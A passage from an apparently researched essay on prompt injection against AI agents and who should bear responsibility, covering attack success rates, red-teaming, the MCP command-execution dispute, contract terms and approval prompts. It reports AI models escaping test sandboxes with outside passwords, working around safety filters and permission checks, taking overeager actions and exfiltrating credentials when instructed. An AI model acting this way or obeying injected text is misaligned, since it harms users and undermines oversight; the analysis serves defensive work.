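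But contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The retailer has an agreement with the software company but probably none with the model developer. The model developer's duty to document weaknesses helps the retailer only if the developer has promised this to the software company and the software company passes the information on. CoSAI advises companies to check the contract at every boundary between layers, but the retailer cannot see or change most of those contracts.

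CoSAI's template for a governance committee has six seats, one for an executive sponsor and one for the lead of each layer. A six-person business would need its entire staff to fill them. A business that small would get more use from the list of vendor evidence, which it can attach to an order without setting up a committee, provided the vendor wants the sale enough to comply.

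## Which party can actually prevent an attack

A contract can give a duty to anyone, but the duty prevents attacks only if its holder has some control. The three positions first differ on where that control lies. Supporters of an upstream duty expect the most from better models, and supporters of a deployer's duty from tighter permissions, while supporters of a layered scheme assume that each party can secure its own layer. Attack tests and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of all three positions.

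### Why the model has no complete fix

Engineers largely ended SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the same fix fails for language models. A language model receives commands and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles them all the same way, by predicting the next token. In the retailer's leak, the employee's request and the attacker's line in the returns form were both part of that sequence.

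Developers can train a model to give priority to the application's instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop the attack completely. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer powers tricks it into using its wider powers for them. They can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The NCSC's advice is therefore to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

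OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". Both companies benefit from not promising more, but the NCSC, which sells no models, came to the same view.

### How often attacks succeed

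The newest independent figures come from a public tracker launched on 1 December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Google's two Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection, Anthropic's models were close behind, and an open-weight model from Nvidia did worst.

Most other published rates come from the developers, though they often use Gray Swan's tests. The table adds results for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder, for Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's report. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is from Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

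| Model | Who measured it | Success on one attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Not given | 2.5% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Not given | 94.3% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic, July 2026 | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |
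| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct attacks only, July 2026 | 0.05% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | Anthropic, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |

The tests differ, so the rows do not form a ranking. Even one model's rate can vary widely by setting. None of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but nearly one in five first attempts succeeded when it used a graphical interface.

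OpenAI's 0.05% is the lowest figure but the least relevant to the retailer's leak. It covers direct injection, and the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model whose attacks OpenAI also uses to train its products, so GPT-5.6 Sol had already been trained against this kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as the malicious returns form did.

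Attack success rates also depend on who is attacking. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack each agent without its user noticing. At least one attack succeeded against every model. When OpenAI recreated part of this competition, its attack tool GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. Criminals with a similarly effective tool would succeed more often than tests with human attackers suggest, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

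Shoppers can chat with the retailer's assistant too, so an attacker can adapt each message to the assistant's last reply. Cisco tested this approach on 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a conversation, and against Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap shows that single-message tests can greatly understate how vulnerable a public-facing assistant is.

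### What a low rate means over many attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Attempts take little effort, since anyone can fill in a public returns form as often as the website allows.

However, real attempts on the same target are not independent, and the formula overstates how much persistence helps an attacker. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic measured a success rate of 5–6% after 100 attempts, while the formula predicts 9.5%. The gap was wider for an earlier model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets probably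 fail early while others resist almost every attack, which would make further attempts on a target that has already resisted many less and less likely to succeed.

An attacker can get around this by changing targets. Suppose 1,000 retailers each use an assistant that an attacker has a 2% chance of breaching within 15 attempts. Someone who makes 15 attempts on each should expect to breach about 20. If the retailers all use the same assistant, a text that works on one will often work on the rest, so the attacker may breach none or several hundred, though the average is still 20.

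These percentages apply only to applications that somebody attacks. A small shop that nobody attacks loses nothing to prompt injection, however weak its model is. But attackers can easily automate attempts on every shop with a public form, so a business cannot count on being overlooked because it is small.

### Lowering the chance of a breach

Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents get more access. The model developer mainly works on reducing the likelihood.

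OpenAI trains GPT-Red and a group of defending models together. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a real failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. If finishing the task weren't required, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. The method seems to work. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and Help Net Security reports that it now succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, with no increase in needless refusals. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs of this type, which no retailer and few application developers could match.

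A developer can also put filters around a hosted model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker that could adapt over 100 tries. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the existing safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so adding a filter helps little unless the filter is good. For Opus 5, two further safeguards cut the rate from 3.7% to zero across 129 browser scenarios. One scans incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions.

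Zero failures in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out failures in practice. If 2.3% of all browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. The result also applies only when those safeguards are on, in products such as Anthropic's Cowork. A software company that builds its own assistant around Opus 5 can't assume it gets the same protection.

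Training also makes agents less likely to exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent, and gave them over 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. No deployer could have produced this improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

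Rare misbehaviour by a model also adds up over many outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a month could see such behaviour up to 100 times a month. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan notes that agents have many chances a day to cheat on their tasks and that the rate to aim for is very close to zero.

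Application developers and deployers can also lower the chance of a breach, mostly by choosing a better model. According to Gray Swan's figures, an attacker with 15 tries is about 40 times as likely to succeed against the Nvidia model as against Gemini 4 Argon. An assistant built on the weaker model would need very good filters to make up the difference. When a retailer subscribes to a finished assistant, the application developer usually chooses the model.

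### Limiting what a breach can do

Only the application developer can restrict what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's text, because the developer writes the harness. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

In the retailer's leak, the rule would let the assistant do only what the person who filled in the form could do, such as look up that person's own order and request a refund. The form would still contain the hidden line, and the model might follow it, but the harness would block access to other customers' records. This protection doesn't depend on how the model interprets the form. The rule makes the assistant somewhat less convenient, because an employee who wants it to read the form and then e-mail a courier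 may have to start the second step separately.

Another design uses two agents. The first reads the form but has no access to e-mail or records, and passes on only a few fixed details, such as the order number and the reason for the return. The main agent acts on those details without reading the form, which contains the attacker's sentence. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the first agent's output more than it would trust the form, because it is then more likely to follow any attacker's instruction that gets through.

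Deployers can limit the damage by restricting which data and tools an agent can use and where it can send data. These limits work even when the model cannot tell that anything is wrong. In a February 2026 test on Anthropic's own staff, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no third-party text to distrust. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as keeping the password file out of reach and blocking the outgoing transfer, would stop such an attack.

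A deployer can set these limits correctly and still lose data if the product has a flaw. Cowork allowed its agent to contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. The restriction allowed the upload because the service's address was approved, and customers could not have removed that address without breaking the product. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting requests that did not carry the session's own credentials.

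Isolation can also make attacks harder to detect. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which keeps the agent away from the rest of the user's files. But the virtual machine also keeps out the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Administrators can retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring. The NCSC wants deployers to watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

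| Precaution | Who can take it | What it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Model developer | Chance | New attacks still get through |
| Filters on incoming text and on actions | Model developer, application developer | Chance | They miss some attacks |
| Marking outside text as data | Application developer | Chance | The model may ignore the marks |
| Reducing privileges after the agent reads outside text | Application developer | Size | Some tasks need extra steps |
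| Blocking transfers to unknown addresses | Platform supplier, application developer, deployer | Size | Data can leave through an approved address |
| Giving the agent fewer records and tools | Deployer | Size | The product may lack the setting |
| Watching for failed attempts | Deployer | Both, if someone responds quickly | Isolation may hide the agent's activity |

Users can do the least to prevent an attack. They can refuse a suspicious action if the agent asks for approval, but that helps only if they read and understand the request.

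### The dispute over MCP's local connections

In April 2026, a security company and the creator of MCP disagreed publicly over who should take a precaution that several parties could take. AI applications often use tools that run on the same computer. Developers add MCP to their products with its official software kits, which start such a tool by running a command from the application's settings. If an attacker can influence those settings, the computer may run the attacker's command instead.

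OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as a flaw in the protocol's architecture that every developer who uses the kits inherits. OX says its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a test package into nine of the 11 online registries of MCP tools they tried. It asked Anthropic to restrict the kits to approved commands or to commands that a tool had declared in advance. By OX's account, Anthropic refused, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking the input.

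OX estimates that the kits have been downloaded over 150 million times and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. OX sells a product that detects the problem, so it benefits from large numbers. Downloads are also a poor measure of risk, because one company may download the same kit many times. An installation is in danger only if something an attacker controls can reach the settings, which is what OX's own product checks for. The roughly 7,000 servers that OX found open to the internet are probably a better guide to how many servers outsiders could attack directly, though some may be well protected.

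The main counter-argument is that a local MCP tool is no riskier than any other package a developer installs. This type of connection is meant to start programs. A programmer who builds agent software made this argument in the reader comments on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The programmer argued that if the kits accepted only approved commands, an attacker who supplies the tool could move the harmful code into the tool itself. On this view, the companies that run the registries should keep malicious tools out.

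In its account of how it contains its agents, Anthropic doesn't mention OX, but it similarly treats local MCP servers as software that a user might choose to install, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. In Cowork, it moved these servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit inside it and some needed to work with other programs on the computer.

The counter-argument is strong for malicious packages but much weaker for a web application that lets a stranger's text reach the settings, because that stranger hasn't persuaded anyone to install anything. An attacker who controls only the text would lose many options if the kits restricted commands. Anthropic's own general case for open protocols also supports restricting commands in the kits. Less than two weeks before the dispute became public, the company had argued that open protocols let developers build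 security into shared infrastructure once, instead of patching it together for each deployment.

But OX overstates its remedy when it says that changing the kits would protect everyone instantly, since existing products would still have to adopt the change. OX's own list of flaws also includes one in Upsonic, an agent-building tool that already restricted commands, where an attacker could get around the restriction.

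Other vendors responded unevenly. OX lists flaws in ten products and marks three (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) as patched. Tom's Hardware had counted DocsGPT among the unpatched, so that fix probably came after the first reports. OX marks Upsonic only as "warning" and lists no fix for the other six. One of the six is Windsurf, a coding tool in which hidden instructions could exploit the flaw without any user action. OX says that Cursor, VS Code, Gemini-CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code were also vulnerable, but that attacks on them required user action. Products built on the same protocol thus differed in how easily an attacker could exploit them, which supports Anthropic's claim that developers have some control.

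The Linux Foundation now governs the standard, but Anthropic still maintains the kits where OX found the problem. Each product's developer controls what reaches those kits.

The easiest first step would probably be a safer default, with the kits refusing unfamiliar commands unless a developer deliberately allowed them. A few maintainers would do that work once, whereas OX counts over 200 open-source projects that must otherwise each check their input. Some legitimate tools would stop working until their developers changed a setting, and the extent of that disruption is hard to estimate. Application developers would still have to check their own input, because the kits' maintainers can't tell which text in somebody else's product comes from a stranger.

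### Which risks have a clear least-cost avoider

For some risks, one party can clearly prevent the loss at the lowest cost. The model developer is this least-cost avoider for attacks that better training can stop, because nobody else can retrain a hosted model. The operator of a tool registry can check a malicious package once, before thousands of developers install it. A deployer can easily remove access that an assistant does not need if the product has a setting for it. If the product lacks that setting, the application developer is the least-cost avoider, because it can add the setting for every customer.

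The application developer is also the clearest candidate for keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools. People who debate whether the duty belongs upstream or with the deployer tend to overlook the developer, although the retailer's leak depended on the developer's harness.

Naming one party is much harder for attacks that get past a well-trained model, because the value of each precaution depends on what the other parties have done. In the earlier example of a retailer with 50,000 records, halving the chance of a breach through better training was worth $2,500 a year. Once the retailer limits the assistant to a single order, the same training is worth 5 cents a year. Across 1,000 such retailers, its annual value falls from $2.5 million to $50. The least-cost avoider is therefore either the model developer or the deployer, depending on whether the assistant can do its job with less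 access.

An agent that analyses sales across all 50,000 customers cannot be limited to a few customers' records. Better model training is still fully valuable there, but so are a harness that keeps outside text away from the agent and a block on sending records out of the company. Responsibility for MCP's local connections is similarly hard to assign, because a safer default in the development kits and each application's own checks both help. In both cases, giving one party the whole duty would leave the others with little reason to take easy precautions.

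## Whether users and deployers can do the checking that contracts assign to them

No party can stop every attack on an AI application, so somebody has to watch what the agent does and step in when it goes wrong. Providers' standard contracts assign most of this work to the customer, who may be an individual subscriber or a company that builds products on the model. The customer controls much of the agent's access to data and tools, but a duty to check the agent's actions reduces risk only if the person checking can recognize dangerous actions and sees them in time to step in.

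### What OpenAI asks of its customers

In section 14 of its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI says that customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give agents, and concludes, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also oversee agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions and messages. If an agent buys something, the customer is responsible for the purchase, must monitor the account and must take any error to the bank or payment company.

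Section 7 covers apps, the connections through which ChatGPT exchanges information with other companies' services. Customers use them at their own risk. OpenAI does not develop or verify third-party apps, and it warns customers in capital letters not to enable one unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI may review apps but doesn't promise to. It accepts no responsibility for data once an app has passed it to another company's service.

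People who build custom versions of ChatGPT for others have a similar duty. They are solely responsible for their instructions and connections, and for any output based on them. OpenAI tells everyone else to use only the versions they know and trust.

These rules apply to both consumers and businesses, and they override the customer's main agreement with OpenAI if the two conflict. The oversight clause is fairly reasonable, because it calls for supervision in proportion to the stakes rather than a check on every step. But OpenAI doesn't state there how likely an agent is to obey a stranger's instruction, and without knowing that, a customer will find it hard to judge how much supervision is enough.

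### Consumer and business contracts

Anthropic applies consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, and different terms to its Team and Enterprise plans and to software that calls its models directly. The coding agent Claude Code and the office agent Cowork are available under both, so two colleagues can use the same agent under different contracts. A small business that buys Pro plans for its staff gets the consumer terms.

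Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on their behalf, such as operating software or processing data. The consumer contract from Anthropic's Irish company has the same clause. Anthropic warns that actions may not work as the user intended and that nobody should rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This advice works for a written answer, which a user can check before acting on it, but less well for an action such as sending an e-mail, which has already gone by the time the user can check it.

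Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave business customers to decide where human review is appropriate and make them responsible for all activity under their accounts. In return, Anthropic promises to protect their content with at least reasonable care. That promise would help if someone broke into Anthropic's own systems, but it probably wouldn't help the retailer, whose assistant sent the records out through an e-mail tool that the retailer and its supplier had given it.

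Other providers take much the same position. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI providers to accept duties of loyalty and care to users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. All four shifted the risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI and xAI also state in their business contracts that they are not the customer's legal agents, meaning parties that act on the customer's behalf and owe it loyalty. A company that builds an AI agent on one of these models can still promise its own customers more than the model developer promised it.

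Business contracts are also starting to mention AI agents. Google Cloud added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and a definition in early 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in October 2026 Google extended its use restrictions, including a ban on high-risk activities, to customers' AI agents.

### Two studies of the terms

The fullest comparison of consumer terms, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), examines six services from the position of an EU consumer: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The researchers answered the same 59 questions for each service, using 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each set of terms, and an adjudicator helped them settle their differences.

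All six providers made the user solely responsible for the model's inputs and outputs, including when a third party complains. None accepted liability for outputs or gave users guidance on controlling them. Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities "unworkable". The user can change only the request, but the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to the request.

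Every provider except Google also banned reverse engineering and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). A cautious user who tests an assistant with malicious instructions before giving it access to their e-mail might therefore break the contract that makes them responsible for the assistant's behaviour.

The two readers gave conflicting answers, or one reported something the other didn't, 86 times. Of these cases, 24 involved Copilot and two involved Le Chat. Mistral, which makes Le Chat, puts its terms in a single document. Microsoft spreads its terms across several documents that also cover its other products, and the link to the terms in Copilot led to a marketing page. If researchers with a list of questions disagree this often, ordinary consumers have little chance of knowing what they have agreed to check.

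For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), two researchers independently read 14 documents covering nine tools for programmers, as they stood on 12 February 2026, and sorted the clauses into ownership, responsibility, use of data and automated use. Providers typically gave users the rights to the generated code along with responsibility for its correctness and legality. Microsoft's GitHub requires users of its coding assistant to ensure that the suggestions they accept don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also ask users for an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims.

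Treude presents the shift of responsibility as common to all nine providers. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, because the only Amazon document in the study was a 2023 service level agreement, a type of contract that mainly covers service reliability.

Neither study focuses on attacks. Pandit and colleagues were mostly concerned with issues such as copyright and illegal content, and both studies mix terms written for agents with terms written for simpler tools. But Treude's main argument does apply to agents. The contracts treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however little the user had to do with it. This made sense when a coding assistant suggested a line and the programmer accepted or rejected it, but it is harder to defend when one request sets off a long series of changes. OpenAI's November terms, which are newer than the version Treude read, make the customer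 responsible for what agents do.

### Liability caps and indemnities

Providers also limit how much they would pay if something went wrong. The table lists some of the limits in force in 2026, including those for unfinished features in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and Google Cloud's business terms.

| Product | Kind of customer | Most the provider would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
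| Grok | Consumer | Fees paid or $100, whichever is more |
| Gemini | Consumer | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more |
| Claude | Business | 12 months' fees |
| Claude, beta features | Business | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less |
| Google Cloud, pre-release features | Business | The contract's usual limit or $25,000, whichever is less |

Someone who pays $20 a month for Claude has paid $120 in six months, so Anthropic would owe them at most $120, even if an agent cost them more. Consumers must also indemnify Anthropic against losses that arise from their use of the service or from the service's actions. Courts may not enforce all of these terms, and Anthropic acknowledges in them that some countries and states do not allow such limits.

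The strictest contract terms for businesses apply to the newest features, which customers and outside researchers have had the least time to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer unfinished features "as is" and without indemnities, and Google tells business customers not to process personal data with them. But new agents often reach customers while they are still classed as unfinished. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* described Cowork as a research preview, although Cowork was already available on every paid plan and could browse the web and work with a user's files.

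Suppose the software supplier pays the model developer $5,000 a month under business terms like Anthropic's, and the retailer's leak of 50,000 records costs $250,000. Even if the supplier proved that the developer was at fault, it could recover no more than $60,000, a year's fees. The contract also excludes some losses altogether, such as lost profits and damage to reputation. The developer's indemnity would not cover the leak, because it applies only to claims that the supplier's use of the model infringed intellectual property.

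The customer's indemnity could matter more. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to data that the customer or its users submit, and the malicious returns form was part of that data. If a shopper sued the model developer over the leak, the developer could argue that the supplier had to take over the defence and pay any damages, on top of the supplier's own losses. The cap of 12 months' fees does not apply to indemnities. A court might read the clause more narrowly, though, and the clause does not protect the developer to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own breach of the contract or the law.

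OpenAI indemnifies business customers against certain copyright and similar claims over the model's output, but only if they have not disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A provider could cover security losses on the same condition, which would give customers a reason to leave the safeguards on and the provider a reason to make them work.

Large customers may get better terms than the standard ones. Anthropic accepts changes that both sides sign, but negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can usually see only the terms that negotiations start from. One altered version is public because Anthropic sells to US government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft. In that version, the product-specific terms apply as they stood when the order began, whereas ordinary business customers have to accept most updates 30 days after Anthropic posts them.

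### How people respond to approval prompts

The most direct way to review an agent's actions is to approve each one before it happens. Claude Code first worked like this. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more, a problem that appeared within weeks.

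An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do damage, and two users each approve 93% of the 1,000. One user checks carefully and refuses the dangerous request, while the other refuses at random and has a 7% chance of catching it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to plant dangerous requests among the harmless ones and count how many each user refuses.

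The decline in attention is therefore more worrying than the approval rate. Anthropic's account of the decline is partly credible because the company is admitting that its own safeguard worked badly. But Anthropic now offers an automatic replacement for the prompts, and it gives no figure for how far attention fell.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. They seem to watch the general direction of the work instead of judging each step. Anthropic warns that this works only for people who are technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent is making a mistake, and that it becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups. It also works better for slow mistakes, such as rewriting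 the wrong part of a program, than for those that happen too quickly to interrupt, such as sending the wrong e-mail.

These findings come from a product for programmers, who can usually read the commands they are approving. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic accepts that its typical user shouldn't be expected to judge, for example, a command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic's help page instructed the same users to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". They can realistically do this only for actions a layperson can recognise as odd. One of the retailer's employees might well stop an e-mail that would send the whole customer list to an unfamiliar address, but only if the assistant showed the address and the attachment before sending it.

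Sometimes even a careful user gets no chance to refuse. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer would download a project to look at a colleague's changes, and the project would contain a settings file written by an attacker. Claude Code would read the file as it started up and run the attacker's command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Users could not prevent this by answering the prompt carefully, because the command had already run. Only Anthropic could fix the flaws, which it did by making the program wait for the user's answer.

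### What developers have put in place of prompts

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox for Claude Code, where the agent can change files in its own workspace without asking but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%, so users could give each one more thought. However, a tired user can still approve a command that runs outside the sandbox.

A later feature, auto mode, lets another AI model make many of the approval decisions. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 10,000 commands and ten of them were overeager, auto mode would stop about eight, miss about two and block about 40 harmless ones. That is far less work for the user than reading 10,000 requests. Whether it is also safer depends on how many of the ten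 a tired user would have caught, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people. The 83% also measures only how well auto mode catches an agent's own excesses, not how well it resists an attacker.

When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic's software determines which actions are safe, and only Anthropic can improve that software. The consumer terms still make the user responsible if it misses a harmful action. The user chose to turn it on, but the alternative was to answer repeated permission prompts, which Anthropic itself considers an unreliable safeguard.

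A person can also approve an agent's plan once, before the work begins. Treude suggests recording separately who starts a task, who approves the plan, who carries out each change and who puts the result into use, so that a company doesn't have to work out who was responsible after a failure. One decision per task is less tiring than one per step. But in the retailer's leak, a plan to open each form, check the order and issue the refund would have looked harmless. The assistant encounters the attacker's instruction only when it reads the form, after the employee has approved the plan. Approving a plan prevents such a leak only if the harness blocks everything outside the plan, and the application developer has to build that restriction.

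Anthropic recommends that administrators set fixed limits, which no approval can lift, for people who cannot judge an agent's actions. It built the first version of Cowork this way, running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no part of the program able to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved part of the agent outside because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside. These limits relieve users of having to check the agent's actions, and an administrator has to set them only once.

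### What deployers can see

A company that lets agents work without approvals can still review what they did. Under OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can see logs and other information about how their staff use it. The terms don't mention such access for the cheaper Business plan, although Business customers have the same duty to supervise agents.

Logs may also contain no sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic points out that once a malicious text has misled an agent, the log contains only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. In its view, the attack leaves no trace, so it inspects the results of tool use before the agent reads them. This is slightly overstated for the retailer's leak, because anyone who looked would notice an e-mail with 50,000 records to an outside address, although a leak of one shopper's address would not stand out. To find the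 cause of either leak, the retailer would need a record of the text the assistant had read, which a list of its actions doesn't include.

Some agents keep notes between sessions, which makes the cause even harder to find. If an instruction gets into the notes, the agent reads it again every time it starts. Someone investigating a strange e-mail today may have to search for a document that the agent read weeks ago.

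OpenAI's rule that customers should enable only apps they know and trust is also hard to follow for long. A company that runs a tool on its own computers can read the code and keep the version it checked, but if another company hosts the tool, that company can change it at any time after the customer approves it. A trustworthy tool can also deliver an attacker's text. Anthropic gives the example of a connection to GitHub that passes every security check and then loads a file containing hidden instructions. In the retailer's case, the malicious form came through its own website, so even a thorough review of every connected app would not have found it.

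The retailer sees less than any of these customers because it rents its assistant from a software company. The software company has the account with the model developer and decides how much of the assistant's activity the retailer can inspect. It can also use its contract with the retailer to pass on the duty to check outputs. The retailer's service staff then do the checking, although they have signed neither contract and probably don't know what either requires of them.

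A customer that discovers a failure may not be allowed to report it. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to.

### When the choice of autonomy is informed

Providers can fairly reply that users choose how much freedom to give an agent, and OpenAI bases its section on agents on this point. A provider does not know which files matter to a customer or whether a deletion is routine. Some users accept more risk for speed, and requiring users to approve every action would only tire them out.

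This justifies the duty only to the extent that the user knows what the agent can reach and roughly how often it fails in that setting, can choose less autonomy without losing most of the product's value, and would bear most of the loss. A programmer who turns off the prompts inside a sandbox, on a personal project with a backup, comes close to meeting these conditions. The retailer doesn't, because it has probably never seen a failure rate for its own assistant and its shoppers would bear much of the loss. Its service staff did not choose the assistant's permissions.

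Contracts give users little help in deciding whether to trust an agent. Anthropic tells consumers that actions may go wrong, which is true whether an agent fails once a day or once in ten years. Treude notes that products rarely remind users of their duties, which most people see only when they create an account. A user's decision can also go out of date, because all six providers in Pandit's study could change the service without notice. Someone who decided to trust an agent in March may be using a different model by June. Providers could easily correct much of this. When a user turns off approvals, the product could show which data the agent can reach and how often attacks succeeded in the provider's own tests of that setting.

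The time needed for checking can undermine even an informed choice. Suppose an employee needs three minutes to process a return by hand and two minutes to check the assistant's work properly. Processing 200 returns would take ten hours by hand, six hours and 40 minutes with full checking, or about 33 minutes if the employee only glances at each return for ten seconds. A manager who bought the assistant to save nine hours has in effect chosen the ten-second glance, even if the contract requires full checking.

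The retailer could keep most of the saving if the assistant asked for approval only before sending customer data outside the company. If that happened with five of the 200 returns, checking them properly would take ten minutes. The employee could reasonably be expected to do this if each request showed the address and the data in full. But the retailer cannot add such a prompt to a rented product, so its staff can do the checking only if the application developer builds the prompt in.

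## Whether buyers can find out how secure a system is

A careful retailer could look for an assistant that shows its staff each outgoing e-mail before sending it. The retailer would also want to know how often attacks on the product succeed, and to hear quickly about any flaw found after it signs the contract. Without test results, it can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, like the used-car buyer in Anderson's example who can't tell good cars from bad. And if it doesn't hear about new flaws, it won't know when to withdraw one of the assistant's permissions or install an update.

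### How AI companies receive reports of flaws

Companies often learn about security flaws in their products from outside researchers. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells researchers where to send such reports and what they may test. Some companies also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. A policy may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. This promise is valuable for AI products because most of the consumer contracts that Pandit and colleagues read forbid jailbreaking.

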